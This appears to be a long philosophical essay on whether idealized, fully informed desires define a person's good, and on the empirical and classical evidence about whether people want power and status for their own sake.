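In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines how strange such a mind might be. A version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy shows him its ideal world, which consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing among tiny machines. It cannot explain the appeal, except to say that the patterns are a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. When Carlsmith is tempted to create a world of happy puppies instead, it warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. He cannot tell whether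 it sees something precious that he is missing or has become an alien, and on the theory he is examining, no independent truth about value could decide the question. So even if enlarging a mind would produce a definite preference, it would be even less clear why that preference should have authority over the original person.

### Why correct the wanting?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks what justifies correcting people's desires. He compares this to charging a watch's battery, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, the watch would be right whatever it showed, and the battery would not matter. Similarly, Enoch argues, correcting desires would make sense if they were meant to track a goodness independent of them. Desire theorists hold that desires themselves make things good, so they need another reason for correcting them.

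Enoch thinks that more plausible results aren't enough to justify correcting desires, because many possible theories could be adjusted to produce them. Lewis observes that people who are unsure of a thing's value try to imagine it more fully, but Enoch thinks this habit is best explained by an implicit belief in independent facts about value. He concedes that a theorist who wants to revise our ordinary idea of value, rather than describe it, is in a better position.

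In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) defends the correction, although he had attacked full-information accounts fifteen years earlier. He points out that Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton all offered their theories as revisions of this kind, so Enoch's concession applies to much of what Enoch criticizes. He also finds it odd to suspect them of rigging the procedure to produce answers they already believed, because hardly anyone can work out what a fully informed person would want.

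Sobel's main argument uses a careful test of which ice cream somebody likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They can do this without knowing which flavour ought to win. Their precautions help her taste what each flavour is like, which is an independent fact but doesn't determine which flavour is better. In the same way, he argues, information gives a person an accurate picture of her options. Without it, she desires an option "as it is falsely imagined to be". If Daniel pictures grateful crowds and there will be none, then in a sense he doesn't want this governorship.

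Enoch also claims that the natural starting point for a desire theorist is actual desire, because only what a person actually wants connects her good to her. Sobel replies that people seldom feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. Few travellers, for example, would refuse to ask local people about restaurants because the advice might give them new desires. Giving authority to every actual desire, on the other hand, would include desires that the person herself disowns.

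Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Even if Sobel's defence succeeds, he acknowledges that it justifies the correction only as far as the correction can provide an accurate forecast. He argued in an earlier article that nobody could have such a forecast for every life. Together, Sobel's two articles support giving Daniel a more accurate picture of the post but cast doubt on a final ranking of all the lives he might lead.

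The ice-cream test also lets testers vary the order of the flavours without changing the taster, because a sip of water removes the last flavour. Nothing comparable would return Daniel to how he was before he spent ten years being obeyed.

### Doing without the ideal self

Murphy rejects the other desire theorists' appeal to hypothetical desires and returns to the desires a person actually has. He compares the worries about full information to older complaints about the hypothetical choice in Rawls's theory of justice. A theory of actual desires avoids Sobel's and Rosati's objections because it has no informed self whose experience or authority they could question.

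Relying on people's actual desires is difficult because people can want things based on false beliefs about them. Donald Hubin, whose view Sobel discusses, counts only a person's actual intrinsic desires. Information helps her satisfy them. On this view, if Daniel takes a governing post and is miserable, his disappointment is a sign that he never wanted to govern for its own sake. Perhaps he wanted to be useful. Sobel thinks this approach might fit our judgments as well as idealised accounts do. Enoch objects that it needs its own explanation of why only some desires count.

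Theories of actual desire also give a definite answer about acquired tastes. Suppose that Daniel has no wish to govern but would love it after a year. In a similar case from Sobel, a man has no desire to taste pineapple but might still benefit from eating it, because he would love it if he did. Theories of actual desire can explain this benefit by his existing desire for pleasant flavours. That explanation fits Daniel less well if governing would create the appetite it then satisfied. On Murphy's and Hubin's views, that future appetite gives him no reason to accept office now. Some readers will count this in favour of such theories, while others will think it leaves out a real benefit.

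Carlsmith still consults imagined, better-informed selves but denies that any of them settles what a person should value. He contrasts people with a robot whose program contains the goal of making paperclips. Anyone could find the robot's values in its program, and more knowledge would only help it make more paperclips. People have conflicting wants and no such goal underlying them, so what a better-informed self would want depends on the procedure used to imagine that self.

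He considers three ways to choose the procedure. The first is to have the person learn all the facts, but facts don't settle a conflict between two things wanted for their own sake, and people who learn them in different orders may end up with different values. The second is to follow how the person now wants to reflect, but she may be torn about that too, and it is unclear why her wishes about reflection should override her other wishes. The third is to follow how an idealised version of her would want to reflect, which makes the definition circular. Many procedures would also lead a person to endorse the one she went through. For example, someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might well describe the brainwashing as a moment of insight.

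Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether becoming informed includes reading it. After reading it, she would say that it does, but that proves little. Ten years as governor might change Daniel in a similar way. He might come back saying that he finally understood what he had been missing, but we would expect a man corrupted by power to say the same.

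Different procedures might still agree on a great deal, and Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously. Few of his plausible idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he would be making a mistake if he did. But he doubts that there is a single authoritative answer beyond such cases. He still accepts that people can be wrong about the means to things they already value, and that they can choose how much weight to give the attitudes of imagined selves. This is less than many informed-preference theorists want. On this view, Daniel can choose to listen to the imagined self who tells him to take the job.

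### What an advisor could explain

Some corrections don't depend on choosing between imagined selves. Shemmer proposes that a fully informed advisor should recommend a desire only if the actual person could in principle accept the reasons for it, or if someone he had good reason to trust could see them. A man whose glass contains petrol could easily accept the reasons for not drinking it, because he can check the liquid and already wants to stay alive.

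New tastes are harder to recommend. In Shemmer's example, a man has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and his advisor has tried vanilla and prefers it. Trying vanilla caused the advisor's preference, but it doesn't give the advisor a reason to offer the man unless vanilla serves something the man already wants. Shemmer objects that telling the man he would like vanilla better if he tried it relies either on a general desire for pleasure, which a desire theory was supposed to explain, or on a preference the man doesn't have.

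Shemmer's restriction seems too strict for ice cream, and Sobel's traveller asking about restaurants is closer to how people think. Most of us want to eat things we will enjoy, and trying vanilla doesn't change the rest of a person's character. The restriction is more convincing when the experience changes the person who is judging. Shemmer imagines an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence permits but doesn't require. The convert wants his actual self to convert too, but the actual self could reasonably refuse.

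Daniel's advisor could tell him that the treasury is empty, that the last two governors left after riots, and that he would see his daughter once a year. Daniel can check each of these facts, and each bears on something he already cares about. The order in which he hears them is unlikely to matter much. They might make him decline. If they don't, the advisor could add that after ten years he would love being obeyed, which Daniel could take as a reason either to accept the governorship or to stay at sea.

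## Do people want power and status for their own sake?

The facts about the island would affect Daniel's wish to govern it differently depending on whether the wish is instrumental or intrinsic. If he wants the post for its pay, because he has school fees to meet, a better-paid job on a ship would do as well, but no ship could replace the post if he wants to rule the island for its own sake. An informed-preference account is therefore likely to keep more of people's desire for power and status if they want these things for their own sake.

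Bertrand Russell applied this distinction to politics in 1938, in a passage that *Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) quotes at length. He contrasted a politician who seeks office in order to enact certain measures with one who wants power as an end and adopts whatever programme seems most likely to bring it.

These two people are hard to tell apart by observation because power and status nearly always bring other benefits. Researchers who study status have mostly tried to measure one of those benefits and check whether status still matters after allowing for it. Economists who study power have instead created artificial situations in which power brings almost nothing else, to see whether people will pay for it.

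### The dispute over status

Anderson and colleagues reviewed research from psychology, sociology, economics and several other fields to test the claim that the desire for status is a fundamental human motive. They took four criteria for a fundamental motive from earlier theories:

- Satisfying it affects a person's long-term well-being and health, and not only her mood.
- It drives many kinds of behaviour in many settings, and affects what people notice and how they feel.
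- It does not derive from some other motive.
- It appears in people of different cultures, ages, sexes and personalities, although its strength can vary.

Only the requirement that the motive not come from another motive is directly relevant to whether people want status for its own sake. How common a desire is doesn't show this, since nearly everybody wants money, mostly for what it buys, and a collector can want a rare stamp for its own sake even if hardly anyone shares the desire.

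The review cites extensive evidence on well-being. Anderson and colleagues (2012) found that people with higher status in their friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods were happier. On average, a person one standard deviation higher in status was about 0.45 standard deviations higher in well-being. When business students moved from their classes into jobs, their well-being rose or fell with their status. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, Tay and Diener (2011) found that feeling respected predicted people's long-term positive and negative feelings better than the satisfaction of any other need they measured.

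These findings suggest that status is good for people, but something can be good for people even if they don't want it for its own sake. Exercise makes many people happier too, including some who dislike it and do it only to lose weight.

Several psychologists deny that the status motive is fundamental. Leary and colleagues, and separately Sheldon, have proposed that it is a by-product of the need to belong, and that people seek status in order to be accepted and liked. Other theorists, including Deci and Ryan, leave status off their lists of basic needs. If the belonging theory is right, the desire for status is instrumental. For example, a woman who wanted a title so that her colleagues would like her would stop wanting it if she learned that they already did.

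Anderson and colleagues answer that status still predicted well-being after researchers accounted for how accepted, included and liked people felt. They also cite an experiment in which participants imagined meeting someone with either a lot of respect and influence or very little. Participants who felt higher in status as a result reported greater well-being, although their sense of being accepted had not changed.

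This is good evidence against the belonging theory, but people might want status for things other than belonging. The review lists others, including influence over joint decisions and better access to scarce resources. If status made people happier by getting them those things, it would still predict well-being after an adjustment for belonging. Also, if the questionnaire measured belonging poorly, some of the effect of belonging would still show up as an effect of status.

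The critics also point to studies in which people who achieve "extrinsic" goals become little happier, and to others that link wanting status with poor psychological adjustment. Anderson and colleagues reply that the studies of extrinsic goals lump status together with money, power and good looks, so nobody can tell what status contributed. That is a fair point, but it also weakens some of their own evidence, because they count rank at work as a measure of status while warning that rank brings power too. Senior employees do have better morale, but the reason may be the respect, the control or the salary.

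### Respect, or more respect than others

Tay and Diener asked people whether others treated them with respect, and everyone can have respect at the same time. Anderson and Hildreth (2016), in *Striving for superiority*, tested whether people want just to be respected or to be respected more than others.

Their laboratory experiment put students into groups of five. The experimenters showed each student false summaries of the others' personalities and of their skill at recognising emotions, and asked her to rate the others' status. They then told her, again falsely, that the group had given her a median rating of either 4 or 6 out of 7, and that the others had received either 4 or 6. Afterwards she answered questions about her mood, self-esteem and satisfaction with life, and the experimenters combined her answers into one score.

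Among the 226 students in the analysis, those who thought they had high status felt better, and so did those who thought the others in their group had low status. Students with a status of 6 felt better when the others had 4s than when the others also had 6s, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .051). Students in groups where everyone had a 6 felt no better than students in groups where everyone had a 4. Anderson and Hildreth conclude that the participants didn't care about their absolute level of status. That conclusion is too strong, because this comparison used only about half of a modest sample, so finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists.

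The design also gave students a practical reason to want the top rating, because the experimenters had said that the ratings would help decide who led the group in a later exercise. A student with the only 6 could expect to lead, while a student whose whole group had 6s could not. The good mood of a student with the only 6 may have come from expecting to lead. It may also have come from what she inferred about herself, since a 6 among 4s is more flattering than a 6 from people who seem to give everyone a 6.

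In the second study, 715 people chose between two imaginary groups. Economists had already used such choices to study income and possessions. In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Solnick and Hemenway asked whether people would rather have more, or have less but more than others. Carlsson and colleagues gave people similar choices about income in 2007, and Anderson and Hildreth adapted their numbers.

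In scenario A, your status was always 5 out of 7 and everyone else's averaged 6. In scenario B, everyone else's averaged 4, and yours was one of seven values. Each participant saw only one version of scenario B.

| Your status in B | Others' status in B | Weight on relative status if A and B seem equally good | Share who chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 75% |
| 4.75 | 4.00 | 0.13 | 66% |
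| 4.50 | 4.00 | 0.26 | 64% |
| 4.08 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 53% |
| 3.67 | 4.00 | 0.76 | 44% |
| 3.50 | 4.00 | 0.88 | 31% |
| 3.33 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 27% |

The weight is 0 for someone who cares only about her own level of status and 1 for someone who cares only about how it compares with other people's. To find it, the researchers took the ratio of your status in B to your status in A, and the ratio of others' status in B to others' status in A, and divided the logarithm of the first number by the logarithm of the second:

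weight = ln(your status in B ÷ your status in A) ÷ ln(others' status in B ÷ others' status in A)

When your status in B is 4.08, this gives ln(4.08 ÷ 5) ÷ ln(4 ÷ 6), or about 0.5. So if you find that version of B exactly as attractive as A, you give equal weight to your own level and to the comparison. Anderson and Hildreth estimated an average weight of 0.52 from all the answers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 0.56. When they asked which group would make people happier, the estimate was 0.56.

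The bottom row of the table is a reason to treat these figures with some care. In that row, your status is five-sixths of everyone else's in both scenarios, but you have much less of it in B. The researchers' formula gives nobody a reason to choose B, yet 27% did. Some may have preferred the smaller gap between themselves and the others in B, and some may not have been paying much attention. Anderson and Hildreth call the study a national survey, but they recruited the participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and the answers had no consequences for the participants. They also suspect that participants understated their competitive wishes to avoid looking bad.

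Even if the average is right, it shows a positional desire, not necessarily an intrinsic one. When only one flat in a building has a sea view, a tenant has to outbid her neighbours to get it, whether or not she enjoys beating them. Before the participants chose, the researchers told them that groups tend to do what high-status members want and ignore what low-status members want. Someone who chose to outrank the others may just have wanted to get her own way.

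### Freedom from other people's control

Research on power has a similar problem, because a person in charge of others also escapes their control. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) found that people in the role of a boss held on to decisions too often, even when delegating would have earned both sides more money. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, showed that people do this partly because they value the right to decide apart from what it earns them. But the decisions in their experiment affected both people, and they acknowledge that they could not tell whether participants wanted to affect someone else's payment or to avoid having someone else affect theirs.

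In *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?*, Lammers, Stoker and colleagues (2016) tested whether people want power for autonomy or for influence over others. In nine studies across Europe, the United States and India, people who experienced their power as autonomy wanted power more, but experiencing it as influence made no such difference. Gaining autonomy also satisfied the desire for power, while gaining influence did not. *Power and Choice* hypothesizes that power and choice both give people a sense of personal control, so someone who lacks one will want more of the other.

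If Lammers and colleagues are right, much of the desire for power is instrumental. Daniel might want to be governor because he is tired of taking orders from a captain. If so, a captain who left him alone would satisfy him nearly as well. The finding that influence did not satisfy the desire for power is ambiguous by itself, because people might want more influence the more they have. It is stronger evidence when combined with the finding that experiencing power as influence didn't predict wanting it. These are general patterns, though, and a minority may still want to control other people.

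### Paying to decide for a stranger

Pikulina and Tergiman (2019), in *Preferences for Power*, looked for that minority with an experiment they call the Power Game. It pairs a decider with a passive partner. If the decider does nothing, both receive $12.30. She can instead pay a fee, which varies by round and can reach $2, to set her partner's payment anywhere from $0 to $16.30. Her own income is certain either way and nobody else can change it, so she gains no freedom by paying.

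She might pay because she cares what her partner gets, out of generosity or spite. The second part of the game tests for this. Suppose she paid $1 and gave her partner $15. She then chooses between that same result ($11.30 for herself and $15 for her partner) and the original $12.30 each. If she wanted her partner to have $15, she should choose the same result again. If she switches to the equal payments, she paid for the chance to set the amount.

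Pikulina and Tergiman ran the game with 288 American undergraduates. About 28% paid for power in the first part but would pay nothing for the same results in the second. Including people who also valued their partner's payment, about 36% valued power. Another 47% behaved as if they cared only about their own money. The 28% gave up more than a tenth of their possible earnings for power and used it erratically, choosing payments across almost the whole range. People who cared about their partner's payment nearly always gave the maximum.

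The researchers then changed the game to find out what people were paying for. When the decider could no longer raise her partner's payment above $12.30, about as many people bought power, but they would pay less for it. When a computer picked the partner's payment at random after the decider had paid, this group nearly disappeared. It also nearly disappeared when the recipient was a charity, although the decider had the same range of amounts to choose from. These results suggest that the buyers wanted to decide something themselves, and to decide it for another person, and didn't simply enjoy having a lot of options.

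The results in Gidseg's working paper *The Allures of Power* (2025), which builds on the Power Game, fit less neatly. Participants could spend up to $2, and each extra cent widened the range of payments they could choose for their partner. Many bought a wider range than they used. In another version, participants controlled only their partner's "points", which had no effect on anyone's earnings. Many paid as much to control points as to control money.

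Gidseg takes this as evidence that people value power intrinsically, and attributes its appeal to discretion, the size of the range a person can choose from. Recognition did not seem to matter, since people spent no more on power when they knew for certain that they were in charge or when their partner would see their decision. This distinguishes the attraction of power from a wish for status, at least among strangers in a laboratory.

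But the result with points can also count against Gidseg's conclusion. Worthless points hardly matter to anyone, so controlling them is barely power over other people. Participants who paid just as much for that control may have liked choosing numbers, or wanted something to do. The result is hard to reconcile with the charity version of the Power Game, in which choosing an amount had almost no appeal without another player to receive it. The 10% of participants who only ever lowered their partner's earnings when they bought power seemed most concerned with real power over others. If they played for money first, they bought much less power over points. They seem to have cared about doing actual harm, so power may have been a means for them.

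Gomez-Martinez and Herz removed the interest in outcomes more directly, by having people choose between two outcomes that they liked equally. A participant first divided points, later converted into money, between two strangers. She could give them 2,000 each, or give one 3,000 and the other an amount that a computer adjusted over ten rounds to find the point at which she had no preference. For example, she might be indifferent when the second stranger got 1,500. She then faced the same two options for a new pair of strangers, and could choose herself or let another participant choose. In some rounds she had to pay to choose, and in others she received a bonus for choosing. Since she liked both options equally and neither affected her own pay, she had no material reason to prefer choosing to delegating.

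The researchers recruited 1,800 people online in six countries and dropped 286 for whom they could find no point of indifference. Of the remaining 1,514, 41.4% would pay to make the choice themselves, 39.8% would pay nothing, and 18.8% would pay to avoid it. Some people who paid may not have been indifferent, because they had answered inconsistently in the first stage. But the average was only slightly lower among the 1,005 people whose answers were fully consistent.

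Gidseg, by contrast, found that very few people dislike power. The studies' designs may explain the difference. In Gidseg's game, people who disliked power could avoid it for free by not buying any, so they looked the same as people who only wanted to keep their money. In Gomez-Martinez and Herz's study, people had to give up money to avoid deciding, and nearly a fifth did.

Those who paid to decide would give up only a tiny sum, on average 8.2% of a fixed payment of 2,000 points, or about 14 pence. This shows that some people value deciding, but not how much they would sacrifice for real authority. Gomez-Martinez and Herz also didn't run a version with a charity or with worthless points, so some participants may have paid because they like making choices of any kind. Their questionnaire offers some evidence against this. People who would pay more to decide put less weight on equality between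 the strangers, and took a more favourable view of army rule and of strong leaders who don't have to bother with parliament and elections. A liking for choice wouldn't obviously go with those attitudes, although the attitudes were far from perfect predictors of who would pay.

These experiments are compatible with the findings of Lammers and colleagues. In the Power Game and in the six-country experiment, most people would not pay to control a stranger's outcome when doing so gave them no additional freedom. Many of them may still want power in ordinary life, where it brings freedom, money and respect.

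One instrumental explanation remains for the people who did pay. They may have been buying the enjoyment of exercising power, and Pikulina and Tergiman describe such people as enjoying the process of choosing for others. Someone who wanted only that enjoyment would have no reason to prefer real power to a strategy game she found equally exciting, while someone who wanted power itself would turn the game down because nobody in it has to do what she says.

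## Would these desires survive full information and reflection?

A person can want power for its own sake and still lose the desire when she learns more. Plato, Epicurus and Adam Smith thought that ambitious people misunderstand what they are after, and would want it less if they understood it. David Hume thought that facts alone could not show such a desire to be a mistake. There are no fully informed people to study, so the dispute rests mostly on argument, although one survey gives some idea of what such a person would learn about status.

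### The despot and the poor man's son

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Polus thinks that orators have great power because, like despots, they can have people killed, take their property and banish them as they see fit. Socrates replies that orators and despots have less power than anyone else in the city, because they do whatever they think best but almost nothing that they wish to do.

He defends this with everyday examples. Someone who takes a painful medicine on a doctor's orders wishes for health, not for the medicine. A merchant who goes to sea wishes for wealth, since nobody would choose the danger of the voyage for its own sake. Plato has Socrates conclude that someone who acts for the sake of a goal wishes only for the goal. A despot exiles a rival because he expects to benefit. If the exile harms the despot instead, Socrates argues, he has done what he thought best but not what he wished.

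The argument resembles Williams's example of the man with the glass of petrol. It is convincing when a despot exiles a rival in order to sleep safely, and then finds the rival's brothers raising an army. It is less convincing when a despot likes being able to exile people for its own sake. To answer that despot, Socrates needs the further claim, which he defends later in the dialogue, that acting unjustly is the greatest of evils for the person who does it. Polus finds this absurd and points to Archelaus, who took the throne of Macedon by murder and seems to enjoy ruling. If Socrates is right, Archelaus lacks knowledge of what is good for people, but an informed-preference account can't take such knowledge for granted.

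Epicurus thought that some desires are neither natural nor necessary and come from empty opinion. An ancient note to his *Principal Doctrines* gives the desire for crowns and statues in one's own honour as an example. The opinion behind it may be one he describes in another of the doctrines, where he says some people wanted to become famous because they thought it would make them safe from others. He says they gained something good if fame did make them safe, but otherwise failed to get what they had wanted in the first place.

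Fame is often a poor way to seek safety, since famous people attract enemies. But Epicurus could treat every wish for honour as a plan for getting something else only because he held that nothing but pleasure and freedom from pain is good in itself. Someone who doesn't share that view can still want to be honoured with a statue after admitting that it won't protect her.

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith describes a poor man's son who looks at how the rich live and finds his father's cottage too small. He imagines that with a palace, a carriage and servants he could sit still and be content. To get them, he puts up with more fatigue and worry in the first month than he would have suffered in a lifetime without them. He serves people he hates and flatters people he despises. He finds only in old age, when he is ill and resentful, that wealth and greatness are trinkets,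 hardly better at giving him ease than the gadgets a lover of toys carries in his pockets.

The son has made a mistake by any informed-preference account, because he wanted greatness for the sake of comfort and it took away more comfort than it gave him. Smith adds that everyone falls into this gloomy view when ill or in low spirits, and that the same person finds palaces splendid again in better health. He thinks the cheerful view is a deception, though a useful one that keeps people industrious. But the son's judgment in old age is doubtful evidence. He knows how his life turned out, but he is also tired and in pain, and it's hard to say how much of his contempt for carriages comes from the knowledge and how much from the pain.

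The story also leaves out the motive that Smith elsewhere considers the strongest. Earlier in the book he asks why people struggle to become rich when a labourer's wages can cover the necessities of life, and he answers that they want others' notice and approval. Liberty Fund's *Portrait of Adam Smith* summarises his reasoning by saying that people look favourably on wealth and success, so they pursue both to win the favour of others. A man who wanted his guests to admire the palace would not be disappointed to learn that it was draughty. Smith also observes that few statesmen who have lost office ever learn to despise the honours they can no longer have. They want office back, though they know from experience what it is like and what burdens it brings.

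Smith's book suggests how facts can still weaken a wish for admiration. He complains of people's disposition "to admire, and almost to worship, the rich and the powerful", and he thinks people want to deserve praise as well as receive it. Suppose the poor man's son wants others to admire his judgment, but learns that his guests admire his carriage and would admire anybody who stepped out of it. He may well stop caring what those guests think, but he would probably still want the respect of people who had a better reason for it.

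### Having status and wanting it

A fully informed person would know how gaining status usually affects people and how wanting it affects them. The studies Anderson and colleagues reviewed mostly concern having status. In *Where I Am and Where I Want to Be*, Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018) measured both the status people had and the status they wanted.

The researchers recruited adults online, most of them American, and analysed the answers of 680 after discarding 109 that looked unreliable. Participants rated how much other people admired them and how much other people liked and accepted them, which the researchers call inclusion. They also rated how much they wanted each by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "Above all, I want to be successful" and "Above all, I want to be accepted". Other questionnaires measured their self-esteem and their usual level of anxiety. The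 figures below are correlations.

| | Self-esteem | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Believing one has status | 0.61 | −0.33 |
| Wanting status | −0.09 | 0.24 |
| Believing others include one | 0.55 | −0.36 |
| Wanting inclusion | −0.27 | 0.28 |

People who thought they had status felt better, while people who strongly wanted it felt somewhat worse. The pattern held when Mahadevan and colleagues used all four measures together to predict self-esteem and anxiety. In that analysis, wanting status predicted higher anxiety (0.21) about as strongly as believing one had it predicted lower anxiety (−0.22).

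Having status didn't seem to reduce the desire for it either. People who thought they had more status wanted slightly more of it, with a correlation of 0.16, whereas people who felt less included wanted inclusion slightly more. Mahadevan and colleagues suggest that having status increases the desire for it. That may be so, but the correlation accounts for under 3% of the variation, and a survey taken at one moment can't rule out that ambitious people are simply more likely to gain status.

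The researchers had also expected status to matter more to people who wanted it more, but they found no sign of this. People who believed they had status tended to have higher self-esteem and lower anxiety, and this was equally true of those who cared a lot about status and those who cared little. This is some evidence against a theory on which status benefits people because they want it, although self-esteem and calm are only part of well-being. Participants also rated both their own status and their own well-being, and people who think highly of themselves may assume that others do too.

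If the correlations reflect causes, it is best to have status without caring much about it. An advisor of Railton's kind might then want a woman to have high standing but stop longing for it. That advice could be hard to follow, because people who stop longing for standing may stop doing the things that earn it. The causes may also run the other way, with anxious people looking to status for reassurance, and Mahadevan and colleagues acknowledge that their survey can't rule this out. Also, people who want success "above all" aren't typical of everyone who would like some respect.

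The bottom row of the table is the best reason not to treat these results as a case against wanting status in particular. Wanting to be accepted was more strongly linked to lower self-esteem than wanting status was, and it was linked to at least as much anxiety. Yet hardly anyone would conclude that wanting to be liked is a mistake. An informed person could reasonably conclude from the study that both desires become harmful when they come before everything else.

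### Facts that leave the desire in place

Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that a passion is unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist or leads a person to choose means that won't achieve her end. Otherwise, he thought, it would not be contrary to reason even to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. By this standard, a despot makes no mistake if he prefers ruling to retirement while knowing that his subjects hate him, that he will sleep badly for the rest of his life and that his son will eventually overthrow him.

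Hume's argument concerns what reason can condemn, and doesn't settle whether the despot would keep his desire. The despot might visit his own prison, see what his orders do to people, and no longer want to give them, as Williams's point about vivid knowledge allows. But if he keeps the desire, then by Hume's argument we can't conclude that he must have missed something.

The philosopher Paul Katsafanas makes a much stronger claim in *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013). Drawing on Nietzsche, he argues that willing power is part of what it is to act. If he is right, reflection could not rid anyone of the will to power, because reflecting is itself an action.

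But Katsafanas uses "willing power" to mean continually looking for resistance to overcome in the pursuit of some end. A climber who takes the harder route wills power, and so does a mathematician who would rather work out a proof than read it. Neither needs anyone's obedience. A despot whose subjects obey him instantly might even have less of this kind of power than the climber does. So Katsafanas's argument would show that every informed person has a taste for difficulty, but not that any of them wants to control other people.

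It's also doubtful that every action aims at resistance. Someone who takes the lift to the tenth floor wants to be there, and obstacles on the way would add nothing to the trip. Huddleston (2016), in *Normativity and the will to power*, asks whether actions have the kind of built-in aim that Katsafanas supposes, and what would follow if they did.

Some theorists would correct a person's character as well as her beliefs. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, describes how a theorist can begin by discounting a man's wish for a wrench that won't do the job and end up asking what the man would want if he were less shy. The theorist then needs to know which personality traits are the right ones, because, as Rosati also saw, a person's desires vary with his traits.

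This bears on the old claim that wise people lose interest in rank, because whoever makes it may have given the imagined wise person a contemplative temperament to begin with. Noggle's remedy is to distinguish the concerns that make someone the person she is from more peripheral ones. It should then be fairly easy to discount the envy a politician began to feel last month when a colleague was promoted. But if ambition has organised her whole life since she was fifteen, a version of her without it may be too different from her to represent her values.

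### Learning where the desire came from

Katsafanas also says that a person is fully active in what she does only if she approves of it and would still approve after learning more about her motives. An ambitious woman might approve of her ambition until she reads that natural selection gave it to her, because ancestors who sought high rank left more descendants. If this history is true, would it discredit her desire?

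Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the general form of evolutionary debunking arguments with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill. On this view, natural selection shaped many of our values but does not favour creatures for being right about what is valuable, so the values it produced lack justification.

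The argument works best against beliefs. If the ambitious woman believes that high-ranking people matter more than others, and learns that this belief was useful to her ancestors whether or not it was true, she should have less confidence in it and may want rank somewhat less. But if she just wants to rank high, she has no belief about value for the history to undermine. Dale and Saad observe that nobody would try to debunk the rules of etiquette in this way, because our attitudes determine what those rules are. On an informed-preference account, a person's attitudes similarly determine what is good for her, which is why Enoch asked what correcting desires was supposed to achieve.

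Evolutionary history can still affect the outcome indirectly. Dale and Saad point out that people might give up a value under ideal reflection because of what they had learned about its origins, and an account based on ideal reflection would then have to drop that value too. Their example is someone whose belief that wasting food is always wrong would not survive such reflection. The same could happen to a desire for rank, but that depends on how people would react to learning its origins, which we can't infer from the evolutionary explanation.

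Parental love is an obvious test of whether learning that a desire evolved undermines it. Natural selection explains why parents love their children at least as well as it explains why people seek rank, yet few parents who learn this love their children any less or think they should. Dale and Saad raise a version of this problem for AI systems. A system that learned to discard prejudices against animals because they stem from tribal instincts might also discard other beliefs with the same source, perhaps including warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family.

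So anyone who wants to debunk the desire for status but keep the desire for love has to point to some difference besides origin. One candidate is that striving for rank no longer does what it did for our ancestors. High rank in a small band may have brought food and mates, whereas a man today can wear himself out to become president of a stamp collectors' club and gain neither. But he never wanted rank because it helped his ancestors reproduce, so the loss of that effect doesn't make his desire a mistake, just as using contraception doesn't make a couple's desire for sex a mistake.

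Another possible difference is that rivalry for rank harms people and love mostly doesn't. That may be a good reason to think worse of rivalry, but it is a moral reason that doesn't depend on where the desire came from. Dale and Saad also mention an argument by de Lazari-Radek and Singer that evolution undermines egoistic values but not universal benevolence. If that argument succeeded, it would undermine the wish to outrank one's neighbours. But a mother's special concern for her own child isn't impartial either, so it would need a separate defence.

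### Wanting to be rid of the desire

A person might disown a desire for high standing even if neither its consequences nor its history discredited it. She might see it as a quirk, like the tendency to give about as much money to help a few victims as to help a great many. People who notice that tendency in themselves often want to correct it because it conflicts with their concern for the victims, which matters more to them.

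A person's wish to be the best chess player in her village may not conflict with any of her other desires. She can know that ten thousand people elsewhere would beat her and still enjoy being first among her neighbours. But if she also wants to be a good friend to the player she beats every week, and notices that she is pleased when he blunders, the two desires conflict and she may wish she were less competitive. The desire for local standing is not in itself an error. Whether a person disowns it depends on what else she cares about, and partly on how admitting to it would look.

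Someone with a great deal of power has more to lose from such a correction. Imagine a dictator who could become richer and safer by opening his poor country to the world, but would lose his hold over it. If he wants power for the comforts it brings, he would accept once he understood the bargain, since an ordinary office worker today has better medicine and dental care than any ancient king. But if he wants people to do as he says, greater comfort won't make up for their freedom to ignore him.

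With full information, the dictator would learn that his ministers praise him because they are afraid, which might spoil the praise for him as the carriage spoiled it for Smith's ambitious son. He would also learn that many other people would like to rule and that they can't all do so. That is a reason to accept a compromise, but people who compromise usually still want what they gave up, so his desire to come first would probably survive. Correcting his wishes might take very little from him, but under a rule like Yudkowsky's, which requires broad agreement, he would lose his position when the machine combined them with everybody else's.

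Some people would also refuse to reflect. A ruler who regards sympathy as weakness does not want to feel his prisoners' fear, and a fanatic whose movement treats doubt as treason would see open-minded reflection as corruption. Their refusal makes no difference to Railton's account, because his advisor is fully informed whatever the actual person thinks of it. It matters a great deal to accounts that try to extrapolate people in the way they would wish, because a man's wish to keep his hatred then helps determine whether he keeps it. A theorist could overrule that wish only by appealing to standards other than the man's own.

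A more accurate and vivid picture of the suffering he causes could strengthen a cruel person's desire for power, because he enjoys picturing it. Most arguments that information weakens this desire assume that people recoil from such a picture. If the cruel person is also proud of his cruelty, he would pass the test of endorsement as well.

### When conscience and ambition share a source

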